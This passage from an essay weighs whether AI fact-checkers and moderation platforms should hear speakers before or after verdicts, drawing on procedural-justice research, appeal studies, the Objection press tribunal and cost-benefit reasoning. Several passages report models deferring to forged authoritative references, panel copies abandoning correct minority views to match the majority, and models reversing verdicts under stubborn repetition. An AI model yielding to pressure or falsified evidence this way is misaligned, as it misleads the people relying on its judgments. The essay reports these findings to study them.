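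Someone also has to check that the speaker's evidence is genuine. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models legal and medical questions along with reference texts that they had subtly altered, for example by changing the date on which a law took effect. Although the instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading, the models still tended to trust false references that looked authoritative, especially in law, and larger models were more prone to this. For an AI fact-checker, the equivalent would be a forged letter on West Point's notepaper. The judge should therefore confirm a speaker's document at the source, by finding the picture in the agency's own archive or asking the academy whether it wrote the letter. If only a phone call can settle the matter, a person will have to make it.

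Using several judges can help, as long as they don't have to agree. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a case until they reached a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority mostly switched to the majority's verdict, whether or not it was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from different models, which did not have to reach a consensus. (All of these scores are low because the researchers had given about half of the judges a false belief.) Separate votes from different models are simpler, and the disagreements among them are also useful. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine models before any challenge was the best easily obtained predictor of which verdicts would later change. If the models split over Caron's photograph from the start, the system could send the case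 to a person.

A platform that hears replies can't tell from its reversals alone whether the replies are helping, because verdicts can change without a reply. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran their fact-checker on the full collections a second time, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed, although the model had received identical material in all but one case. In *Jagged Judges*, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question or altered it trivially. To find out, the platform would have to judge a sample of contested cases twice, once with the speaker's reply and once without, and have people who can contact the sources establish which verdict was right.

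## Whether a hearing makes verdicts more acceptable

A hearing that leaves an AI judge no more accurate may still be worth holding if people accept its verdicts more readily afterwards. It matters who has to accept them. If Grok had given Aymeric Caron a hearing about his photograph of the girl in Gaza, he would have known what he had sent and whether anybody had answered it. Somebody reading the verdict would have seen a line or two of his reply at most. Most of the public would have seen neither the verdict nor the reply, but many people have a view on whether an AI should be judging lawmakers' photographs. An experiment on speakers is therefore weak evidence about how readers or the public would react, as is an experiment on either of those groups about speakers.

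### Why people accept decisions that go against them

The American psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, not only because they benefit from the results. In his account, people want a chance to give their side (voice), decisions based on facts and on rules that apply to everyone (neutrality), respect, and an explanation. A fact-checker could offer a senator all four by telling her what seems wrong with her post, reading her answer, judging the post by the standard it applied to her opponent, and publishing its reasons.

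The explanation matters partly because it lets the person who lost check the rest of the process. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues from Tyler's work that even an accurate decision looks arbitrary to people who can't tell why a system made it. According to Bies, in *Beyond 'Voice'*, justifying a decision also affects how fair people think it is, independently of whether they had a say. A platform that can't hear every speaker could therefore still gain some acceptance for its verdicts by naming its sources, which Grok usually doesn't do.

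Psychologists disagree about why people value a chance to speak. Thibaut and Walker, who ran the 1973 experiment on partisan law students with Allan Lind, thought people wanted to control the outcome. Lind and Tyler later argued that people also see a chance to speak as a sign that the authority takes them seriously. If people wanted only control, speaking after the decision should have no value to them.

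In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether having a say makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the outcome. They set students a target for a task. Some students could comment before the experimenter settled on the target, some could comment only afterwards, and some had no say. The students who commented afterwards couldn't influence the target, but they still rated the procedure fairer than those who had no say. Those who commented beforehand rated it fairest, so the hope of influence seems to explain part of the effect of having a say, but not all of it.

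### Hearings that change nothing

Given Lind's result, a dishonest platform could add a box labelled "tell us your side", send the replies to nobody and still see its fairness ratings rise. Speakers might not have to use the box for this to happen. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not.

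Language models make empty hearings, in which the speaker's reply has no chance of changing the verdict, cheaper and more convincing. Speakers can usually recognise a form letter, but a model can thank them, summarise their argument correctly and explain sympathetically why the verdict stands.

People resent a hearing they recognise as a sham. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, cite research by Tyler showing that people must experience their participation as meaningful. They also cite a 2002 study in which speaking up made people think a procedure *less* fair if they believed their words were unlikely to influence the result. A platform that never changes a verdict may therefore eventually lose its users' goodwill. But that risk protects speakers poorly, because most of them rarely appeal and can't see what happens to other people's appeals.

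Satisfaction surveys can't show whether a platform considers users' replies or only appears to, but an auditor could test this by appealing verdicts known to be wrong. Some appeals would include decisive evidence, such as a photographer's original file, and others only a bare denial. If the evidence made no difference to how often verdicts changed, the platform would not be considering replies, even if users were satisfied with the process.

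### What speakers think of appeals

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several kinds of appeal in a large online experiment on algorithmic moderation. None did better than having no appeal on how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decisions, or on how much control they felt they had. Research on voice would instead suggest that an appeal softens the loss of a Facebook post.

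The appeals that participants wrote suggest a reason. Besides disputing the decision, participants objected to the purpose of content moderation, to automation and to the inconsistency of the whole system, and a reviewer does not address those objections by restoring one post.

Someone can win an appeal and still think the system unjust. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its real-name rule. Facebook's software had been systematically suspending Native Americans with surnames like his. Facebook let him have his name back, but individual appeals like his did not change the software. "They let me change my name back, but what about you," he asked other users through the *Washington Post*. Facebook changed its process only after the community had turned to the press.

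Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues also held nine workshops with 33 people from groups that have had trouble with moderation: artists, LGBTQ+ users, and Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. In their designs for contesting decisions, the participants asked for more representation, better communication and compassion. Communication and compassion resemble the explanation and respect in Tyler's account, and an "appeal" button alone provides neither.

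Real appeals can be worse than any of the designs in an experiment. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with people who had lost their accounts. They found the appeals system opaque, unfair and unjust, and transgender people and sex workers faced particular barriers. People who had recovered their accounts within a day might have judged the system less harshly, so the interviews are better evidence of how appeals fail than of how often they fail.

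People seem to value appeals more when they are only choosing a system. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. Offering an appeal to a human made people 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and a meaningful explanation added 12.8 points. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% added 28.5 points, so an appeal had more than half the effect of that large gain in accuracy.

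Applicants valued an appeal about as much in systems that made few mistakes as in systems that made many, which suggests they wanted it for more than correcting mistakes. Wang and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 3 points. Suppose applicants wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, and expected it to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. It would then help 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at an error rate of 10%, and 15 at a rate of 30%. Judging by their choices, applicants valued each point of accuracy at about 1.4 points, so the appeal should have been worth about 7 points in the first case and 21 in the second. If they expected it to reverse only one wrongful rejection in ten, the difference would be small enough to fit the result, but the appeal should then have been worth only 1 to 4 points, far below the measured 15.6.

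Error correction therefore seems a poor explanation of what these people wanted. But the calculation assumes that they weighed the numbers in proportion, and people choosing quickly between imaginary systems may just like the word "available". They may also have taken the option to appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. The appeals were also free and instant, unlike most real ones.

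### When a machine is listening

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether people see any point in a hearing before a machine. They gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man called John Smith, who was seeking a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always lost. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace the reasoning behind the decision. In a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. A second study, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and these were the average effects on their ratings:

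| Change to the procedure | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Anyone can trace the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second study, a hearing added 0.36 points when a human decided and 0.23 when an algorithm did, a difference that could be due to chance. But the first study also found a larger gain with a human, 0.47 points compared with 0.13 for an algorithm, so people may well value a hearing before an algorithm, but less than one before a human.

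If the effects simply add up, an AI judge that offers a hearing and traceable reasoning would seem about as fair as a human judge who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison is slightly unfair in a court, because the human judge could also offer both and would then still seem fairer. It is more realistic for a platform, where the alternative may be a hurried moderator who offers no hearing.

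They also examined why participants rated the algorithm lower. In the second study, doubts about its accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, and the feeling that John had less of a voice for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, and the data come from 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Still, the results suggest that an AI judge with a good public record of accuracy would lose much of its disadvantage.

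Critics doubt that the feeling of a fair hearing would last. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges only try to make people feel they have had justice, and that this feeling "does not survive its first contact with reality" because the machines compute and do not deliberate. The robot court studies can't refute this, because their participants only read about John's hearing and had no contact with a robot judge themselves. They were therefore a sample of the wider public rather than of speakers.

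### What the wider public thinks of the judge

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested bystanders' views of moderation. They showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove or keep posts on which people disagreed sharply. Each participant saw four decisions and read that they came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users, but the researchers had chosen the outcomes at random. Participants' answers to five questions about each process gave it a legitimacy score with a 20-point range.

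The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. Agreement with the outcome mattered far more. The gap between people who most agreed with a decision and those who most disagreed was about 7.4 points, and one step on the five-point agreement scale made as much difference as replacing the algorithm with experts.

Pan and colleagues did not test hearings, but comparing their results with the robot court studies gives little reason to expect that a hearing would win the public over. In the robot court studies, a hearing raised ratings by about 5% of the length of the scale. In Pan's experiment, agreement could move them by 37%. The questions differed and the 37% compares extremes, but a supporter of the senator who thinks her post was true will probably not accept a "false" label after learning that someone called her office.

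The jury's poor showing might also worry supporters of Community Notes. Some participants feared that jurors would impose their own views, and one objected that they "could be just about anybody". Community Notes is meant to address that fear by requiring agreement between opponents, a rule these juries lacked. Half the participants called the algorithm the most impartial of the four, but slightly more people named it the least trustworthy than named it the most trustworthy.

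A hearing may improve a speaker's opinion of the institution more than it helps them accept the verdict. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, review research in which fair outcomes mattered more for people's satisfaction with a result, while fair procedures mattered more for their view of the body that produced it. A speaker might still hate the label but think the fact-checker decent.

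Abiri argues that appeals and reasoned opinions can justify how a company moderates speech, but not why it should have that power at all. Meta's Oversight Board works much like a court, but no political community gave Meta its authority. Someone who objects to Elon Musk's company ruling on the truth of her posts would have the same objection after a flawless hearing. Abiri proposes that institutions the public already recognises take part in setting the rules.

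### Why the experiments disagree

People probably imagine hearings that are better than real ones. Those who read that John "has an opportunity to present his case in person" can picture an attentive listener, and Wang's job seekers could picture a prompt and competent reviewer. The people who lost Instagram accounts, by contrast, described the procedure they got. Vaccaro's participants at least had to write appeals, and they were no more impressed than people who had no appeal.

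The effect of being heard also has to be separated from the effect of winning. John lost in every story, so a good result can't explain why his hearing seemed fairer. On a real platform such as TikTok, many people who appeal win, and they will presumably approve of almost any procedure that restored their video. A platform that wants to know whether its hearings make verdicts acceptable should ask the people who lost. Wang and colleagues summarise research by Brockner and Wiesenfeld as showing that procedural fairness matters most to people with unfavourable outcomes, which is another reason to ask them.

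In Wang's experiment, people were 27 points more likely to choose a system if a human was involved in the original decision. In a 2023 experiment on loans by Yurrita and colleagues, adding a human supervisor did not improve perceived fairness. Wang and colleagues suggest the results differ because the human in their experiment made the decision, while the one in the loan study only supervised. In a study by Lyons and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. So the European rule that staff must supervise decisions on complaints may do little for acceptance if staff only approve an AI's draft.

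The studies also use "acceptance" to mean different things. Wang's job seekers rated their willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 on a five-point scale, but rated the legitimacy of the practice at 2.85. People who need a job or an audience will put up with a procedure they think is wrong, so a platform shouldn't assume that users who stay have consented.

### Readers who see the answer beside the verdict

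Printing a politician's answer might make a fact-checker look fairer to readers. The experiments on false balance suggest that it could also weaken the correction, although nobody in those experiments was answering a verdict on their own words.

The survey experiment in Carson et al. (2023) could be adapted to this problem. With 8,235 participants, it varied the source of a fact-check on disinformation about former Australian prime minister Scott Morrison's response to flood victims, to measure public trust. A new study could keep the source the same and vary the reply, showing some readers the verdict alone, some the verdict with a bare denial, and others the verdict with a denial and supporting evidence.

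Such an experiment should include wrong verdicts as well as right ones, because a wrong verdict lowers readers' trust in a true claim and a good reply should restore some of that trust. A bare denial doesn't help readers tell wrong verdicts from right ones. If a fact-checker is right nine times out of ten, and denials reduce the effect of every verdict by the same amount, they will do nine times as much harm as good. Evidence should do better, since speakers with a true claim are more likely to have some. Until somebody runs the experiment, it is sensible for fact-checkers to give space to a speaker's evidence and report a bare denial in a few words.

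As for trust in the fact-checker, the reply may matter less than whether readers like the verdict, if they are anything like Pan's participants.

### Whether a hearing has worth apart from its results

Two legal philosophers whom Chen and colleagues discuss give reasons to hesitate before dropping hearings, even if an AI judge were so accurate that no reply ever changed its verdict and speakers felt no better for replying. Somebody who values hearings for their results would drop them in that case.

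Lon Fuller held that adjudication differs from other ways of settling things in that the affected person takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. He wrote that whatever destroys the meaning of that participation "destroys the integrity of adjudication itself". Jeremy Waldron argues that procedures like these belong to the very idea of law, because law respects people as having "a view or perspective of their own" on how a rule applies to them.

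The job seekers in Wang's survey seem somewhat sympathetic to this view, since they valued an appeal about equally whether errors were common or rare. But a survey of what people want doesn't establish what anyone owes them, because people can be satisfied with a procedure that wrongs them, such as a convincing sham hearing.

A sham hearing is also a problem for Fuller and Waldron's side. If a hearing had worth regardless of its effect on the verdict, a reply box connected to nothing should have that worth too, and it plainly doesn't. The best answer is that respecting someone means considering what they say, and a judge who is considering an answer must be ready to change the verdict if the answer is good enough. The worth of a hearing then depends on replies being able to succeed, however rarely they do. A judge can show respect even in a hopeless case by listening with an open mind. Lind's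 students who commented on a target that was already final felt better, but nobody was considering what they said.

People disagree about whether software can listen in this sense. Chen and colleagues infer that if machines can't respond to reasons, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms for Fuller. Current language models do change their verdicts in response to good arguments, but they also change them in response to stubborn repetition, which is another way of failing to respond to reasons. Developers can test for that failure and reduce it. Waldron's demand for respect is harder to apply to a machine. One could say that the respect comes from the people who designed the procedure and bound themselves to its results, much as a legislature can show respect through a law. The Nation's critic would presumably reply that nobody has listened to the speaker.

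Even if a hearing is valuable in itself, that gives a platform a reason to hold one but does not determine how much delay or expense is justified. Readers who might act on a false post about a medicine deserve consideration as well as its author. The reason for a hearing is strongest when the verdict amounts to an accusation or takes something from the speaker, as when people called Caron a spreader of disinformation, and it is weak when a chatbot corrects the date on a stranger's holiday photograph.

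## Time, cost and abuse

Even a hearing that would improve a verdict can come too late to help readers, or cost more than the verdict is worth. Some people will also use hearings to wear down the other side.

### What waiting costs

Grok answers too quickly for anyone to consult the speaker first. Wack and Warren say it typically takes seconds, although it took a few minutes in Bobek and colleagues' 2025 sample. Community Notes writers are also quick. On the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that received a note, the median note came half an hour after somebody asked Grok. Raters take much longer, which was one of the Oversight Board's complaints.

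| Procedure | Usual time or time limit |
|---|---|
| Grok answers a question on X | Seconds to a few minutes |
| A contributor writes a Community Note | About half an hour after a question to Grok |
| X displays the note | About 26 hours |
| A reporter waits for comment on a simple question | About a day |
| A newspaper replies to a platform under the European Media Freedom Act | 24 hours |
| A fact-checker answers a dispute on Instagram (2024 target) | Three business days |
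| An EU dispute body decides | 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases |

Suppose a false post about when the polls close gets half of its views in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. If a correction appears after t hours, the share of the audience that has already seen the post without it is

1 − 2^(−t/6)

If a post gets half of its views in its first six hours, a correction after three minutes would miss fewer than 1% of the viewers, and one after an hour would miss 11%. If the fact-checker gave the author a day to comment, the correction would miss 94%. The six-hour figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the post took a week to get half of its views, a correction after a day would miss only 9%.

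Platforms can see how fast a post is spreading, so they don't need to treat every post as an emergency. A platform with a duty to ask first might still classify most of its verdicts as urgent. Requiring it to record the post's view count each time it skips a hearing could make this harder, because an auditor could check the figures later. The calculation also assumes that the verdict is right, but readers are better off missing a wrong one.

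### An AI tribunal for the press

Aron D'Souza founded Objection because he thought the courts were too slow and expensive for people the press had wronged. He had worked with the investor Peter Thiel on the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker, which had published a sex tape of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. In *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire*, Smith (2026) reports D'Souza's estimate that the case took ten years and cost $10 million. Objection, which Thiel also backed, promised a ruling in 72 hours. Fees ran from $2,000 to $15,000, and the more expensive cases got more experienced investigators. Anyone who identified themselves could challenge a public statement, even one that didn't mention them.

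On 21 April 2026, Gary Baum of *The Hollywood Reporter* learned by email that Michael Sackler, a film financier and an heir to the Purdue Pharma fortune, had paid to challenge an article Baum had written about him five years earlier. The email led to a page headed "Sackler v Baum (2026)", where a clock was counting down to a verdict, according to the extract from Baum's account on beSpacific. Sackler complained about a quotation in which an inequality researcher said Sackler was "seeking an identity makeover" through his ethical investment firm. This was an odd choice for an early case, because the quotation is an opinion about Sackler's motives, and under Objection's *How It Works* vague opinions should not get past intake. Baum replied that his publication believed the article stood on its own, and asked to write about Objection instead.

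Objection's *Author Notifications & Rights* allowed the company to notify authors by email, phone, direct message or postal mail, or in a comment under the article. But Objection sent an email only if the complainant had supplied the address. The complainant could also pass on a link. The notice identified the disputed claims and the complainant's reading of them, which is more than people get when Grok calls their posts false. It gave the author 24 hours to respond. That might be reasonable for a post that is spreading fast, but Baum's article was five years old, and Objection would have lost nothing by giving him a month.

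An author could propose a different reading of the words, or offer a correction, a retraction or an apology. If the complainant accepted the offer, the case ended without a public verdict, according to Objection's *Author FAQ*. Otherwise both sides could submit evidence and an investigator looked for more. Five language models then voted for "true", "false" or "insufficient evidence". The author bore the burden of proof, and the panel needed at least 51% confidence in one interpretation. Complainants did not have to submit any evidence, according to Objection's *Glossary*.

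Under Objection's *Declining & Default Judgment*, an author could refuse to take part but would lose by default if the complainant's case met a minimum standard. The permanent record would show that the author was "notified but chose not to participate", and the author's credibility score, the Honor Index, would fall. Ofcom's code also has broadcasters report that somebody refused to appear, but the broadcaster remains responsible for its own allegations and doesn't keep a score of people who decline to answer.

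### Why confidential sources scored low

Objection ranked evidence by how close it was to the event, according to The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*. Court filings, emails and transaction records ranked highest, and anonymous sources without a traceable origin ranked lowest. D'Souza argues that journalists can use such sources to make unsupported allegations, which does happen, because nobody can check what the sources say. According to Popular Information's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI*, his solution was for reporters to upload information identifying their sources so that the AI could assess it.

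Many sources talk only because the reporter has promised not to identify them. SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media* discusses an article in *The Atlantic* that accused the FBI's director, Kash Patel, of excessive drinking and unexplained absences. The *Atlantic* article cited more than two dozen people, all anonymous. Patel denied the claims and sued, and D'Souza thought the dispute was ideal for Objection. Even if such an article were entirely true, a reporter who kept those promises would bear the burden of proof before the tribunal and have almost nothing to show. The tribunal shouldn't count the missing proof against the article when supplying it could get somebody fired. Franz Wild, editor-in-chief of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, told Smith that even courts don't generally require reporters to identify their sources.

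Objection also relied on anonymity. One of its cases concerned Hannah Broughton, a British reporter who had written that Amazon made warehouse staff work around a dead colleague. The Intercept found that Objection listed the person examining her article only as an "anonymous investigator". D'Souza explained that somebody rich and powerful might otherwise bribe the investigator, and said the name would be released when the case ended. Reporters protect their sources from powerful people for similar reasons. Broughton had taken the story from another outlet and credited that outlet. Objection's evidence included other publications that had repeated the story but omitted the original report, which is surprising for a system that ranked evidence by its closeness to the event.

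### A hearing nobody agreed to

D'Souza points out that newspapers judge people without their consent and that few of those people can afford to sue. He is right about both, but most of them could not afford his remedy either. Roush (2026), in *The website putting journalists on trial*, quotes him describing the ideal customer as someone with "low distribution but high wealth".

Critics thought Objection would mainly help rich people intimidate reporters. Dawes (2026), in *Peter Thiel is building a parallel justice system*, argues that it made quasi-legal harassment much cheaper. He adds that the Gawker case was a poor model for a tribunal on truth, because nobody disputed that the tape was real. Chris Mattei, a defamation lawyer quoted by Williamson (2026) in *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists*, said Objection "seems like a high-tech protection racket". Salon's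 *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* argues that the verdicts bind nobody if journalists refuse to take part, but that the prospect of a permanent score could still make them hesitate to cover the wealthy. Both claims could be true, but the second is only a prediction, since the site was open for about six weeks.

Objection took the site down in late May. A notice said the company was "rebuilding for an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told The Intercept that customers had asked for more complex investigations and would pay much more for them. He confirmed to Williamson that he planned to relaunch after "significant retooling". In June, Baum reported that the company claimed to have dozens of cases, and in July he discussed his own case on WBUR's *Objection* (2026). No news of a relaunch had appeared by early December 2026.

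Objection's rules offered more of a hearing than almost any other AI verdict, with notice, a reply, published evidence, written reasons and an appeal. But Baum had no reason to accept its authority. A court can rule against somebody who doesn't appear because the law gives it that power, and an arbitrator can do so because both sides agreed to arbitration. To get this consent, Objection offered a contract that people could give reporters before an interview, committing both sides to its arbitration. Popular Information doubts that any serious reporter would take part.

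D'Souza told Smith that the rulings would have the same authority as a newspaper article. That seems fair, and by that standard the procedure was flawed, because a newspaper that accuses someone has to support the accusation itself and cannot simply report that the person had 24 hours to disprove it. Objection could have asked Baum for comment, accepted the burden of proof and reported his silence without lowering his score. It would then have been an expensive fact-checker, and the main remaining criticism would have been that one side was paying.

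### Complaints as a weapon

To discourage bad complaints, Objection relied mainly on its fee, a ban on anonymous participants and limits on coordinated campaigns against the same person. The Honor Index scored authors and not complainants, so it would not have penalised somebody who brought one hopeless case after another. Sackler could easily afford the $2,000 fee, but it would have kept out most people whose photographs Meta has mislabelled. Authors had to gather evidence unpaid, and Objection invited them to add a "bounty" of their own if they wanted a better investigation.

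Free appeals are easy to abuse because software can now write complaints by the thousand. If a reviewer spends six minutes on each, 10,000 complaints take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. People with real grievances have to wait while reviewers get through the generated complaints.

Under Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, platforms suspend complaints from people who keep sending plainly unfounded ones. The platform must warn them first, and the suspension can last only for a reasonable period. The platform must judge each case individually, considering the number of unfounded complaints, their share of everything the person sent, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intention. The share matters because a limit on numbers alone could silence hate-speech monitors such as digiQ, which file many complaints and win most of them. The platform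 also has a conflict of interest, since it decides whether its own critics are a nuisance. Its warning should therefore list the complaints it considers unfounded, so that an outside body can check them.

Suspending one account does little against a campaign that uses thousands, and a coordinated group of raters can suppress an accurate note. A platform can group near-identical complaints and decide them together, but someone should check that they are the same, to avoid another mistake like the one over Evan Vucci's photograph.

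A complainant with good lawyers may be able to get an article removed with a single letter. Reuters published an investigation into Appin, an Indian company that it said had become a leading cyberespionage firm. Appin persuaded an Indian court to order Reuters to take the article down. Techdirt, an American technology site, wrote about the order and received a demand to remove its own article, although it was not a party to the case. It refused, with help from the digital rights group EFF, and heard nothing more. Several other publications gave in. Reuters eventually won and restored its investigation, but as of September 2026 the legal site Lawfare had not restored the full text of its article.

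These were news publishers, but a fact-checker with five employees would be no better able to fight. A small organisation that pays for every hour of legal advice may, like a chatbot, give in to someone who keeps arguing. A hearing before people therefore needs the same limit on replies as one before an AI judge, and only new evidence should reopen the case.

### Weighing a hearing against its burden

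In 1972, officials decided that George Eldridge, who received federal disability benefits, was no longer disabled. They told him why and let him answer in writing, then stopped his payments before he could have an oral hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled that this was enough. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much an extra procedure would reduce it, and the burden that procedure would place on the government.

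Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before officials could cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and decisions about them rested mostly on medical reports, so the court thought an oral hearing would add less. It was also wary of reversal rates, which for disability decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on what one counted. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped. The court had looked at the typical recipient, which can hide how much a delayed hearing harms a particular person.

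The ruling doesn't bind X or Meta, but the same reasoning can help them choose a procedure. Roughly, an extra step is worth taking if

(reduction in the chance of a wrong verdict) × (loss from a wrong verdict) > cost of the step + harm from the delay

The reduction can be negative if the judge gives in to bad arguments too easily. The formula also ignores any value a hearing has apart from preventing mistakes.

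Most chatbot answers don't justify hearing the speaker beforehand. Few people see a typical answer from Grok, so an error usually does the speaker little harm, while the delay would deprive the user of a quick answer. Reviewing replies would cost less than one might expect. Wack and Warren's 47,899 queries were a 10% sample from two months, which implies about 8,000 a day using the phrases they searched for. If X notified the speaker each time and 5% replied, five full-time reviewers could read all the replies at six minutes each.

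xAI could afford to notify posters immediately after Grok answers and to keep the posters' evidence for when someone else asks about the same claim. It should pay for this because it chose to publish the answers. If an answer contains an accusation or starts to spread, as happened with Senator Bernie Sanders and Aymeric Caron, a person should review it quickly. Until then, Grok should label the accusation "unverified" unless it can cite a source for it.

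When a label comes with demotion, the speaker loses readers as well as credibility. If a true post would otherwise spread at the same rate as the false one about the polls, 94% of its potential audience would see it within a day, so an appeal that takes three business days restores almost nothing. But a false post does its harm just as fast, so the platform can apply the label immediately, with its grounds, as long as it handles appeals within hours, while the post is still spreading. It could start with appeals that include evidence a reviewer can check at a glance, such as Vucci's original. If the post is spreading slowly, the platform has time to ask the speaker before applying the label. The platform should bear the cost of appeals, as it already does for internal complaints in the EU, and should control abuse by suspending repeat offenders, not by charging a fee.

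Before publishing a finding that names a person, a fact-checker should normally ask that person for a response. The article may damage their reputation for years, and they may have the only decisive evidence, as Pete Hegseth did. A day's delay rarely matters much, but a warning that a named seller's medicine is dangerous can go out at once, with the reply added later. The publisher should pay for requesting and reading the response, which costs little. If a customer commissions the verdict, as Sackler did, the fee should also pay the author for a reasonable amount of time spent answering, whoever wins. Otherwise anyone with $2,000 can make a reporter do unpaid work.

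An account penalty can justify the fullest hearing, partly because errors accumulate. Suppose three strikes trigger a penalty, one strike in ten is wrong and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all three strikes are right is 0.9³, or 73%, so 27% of penalties would rest on at least one wrong strike. If a penalty costs a creator $900 in lost income and a review catches half of the penalties that rest on a wrong strike, it saves an average of about $120 per case, which would pay for a good deal of a reviewer's time.

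Delay also does less harm here, because the platform can still label and demote each false post while it considers the penalty. It should send the grounds for every strike, accept evidence and have a person decide before the penalty begins. As an exception, it could penalize accounts running scams first and review the decision within a day or two. The platform should pay for the review. If it acts first and was wrong, it should also repay the lost income, as the government would have repaid Eldridge if he had won his later hearing.
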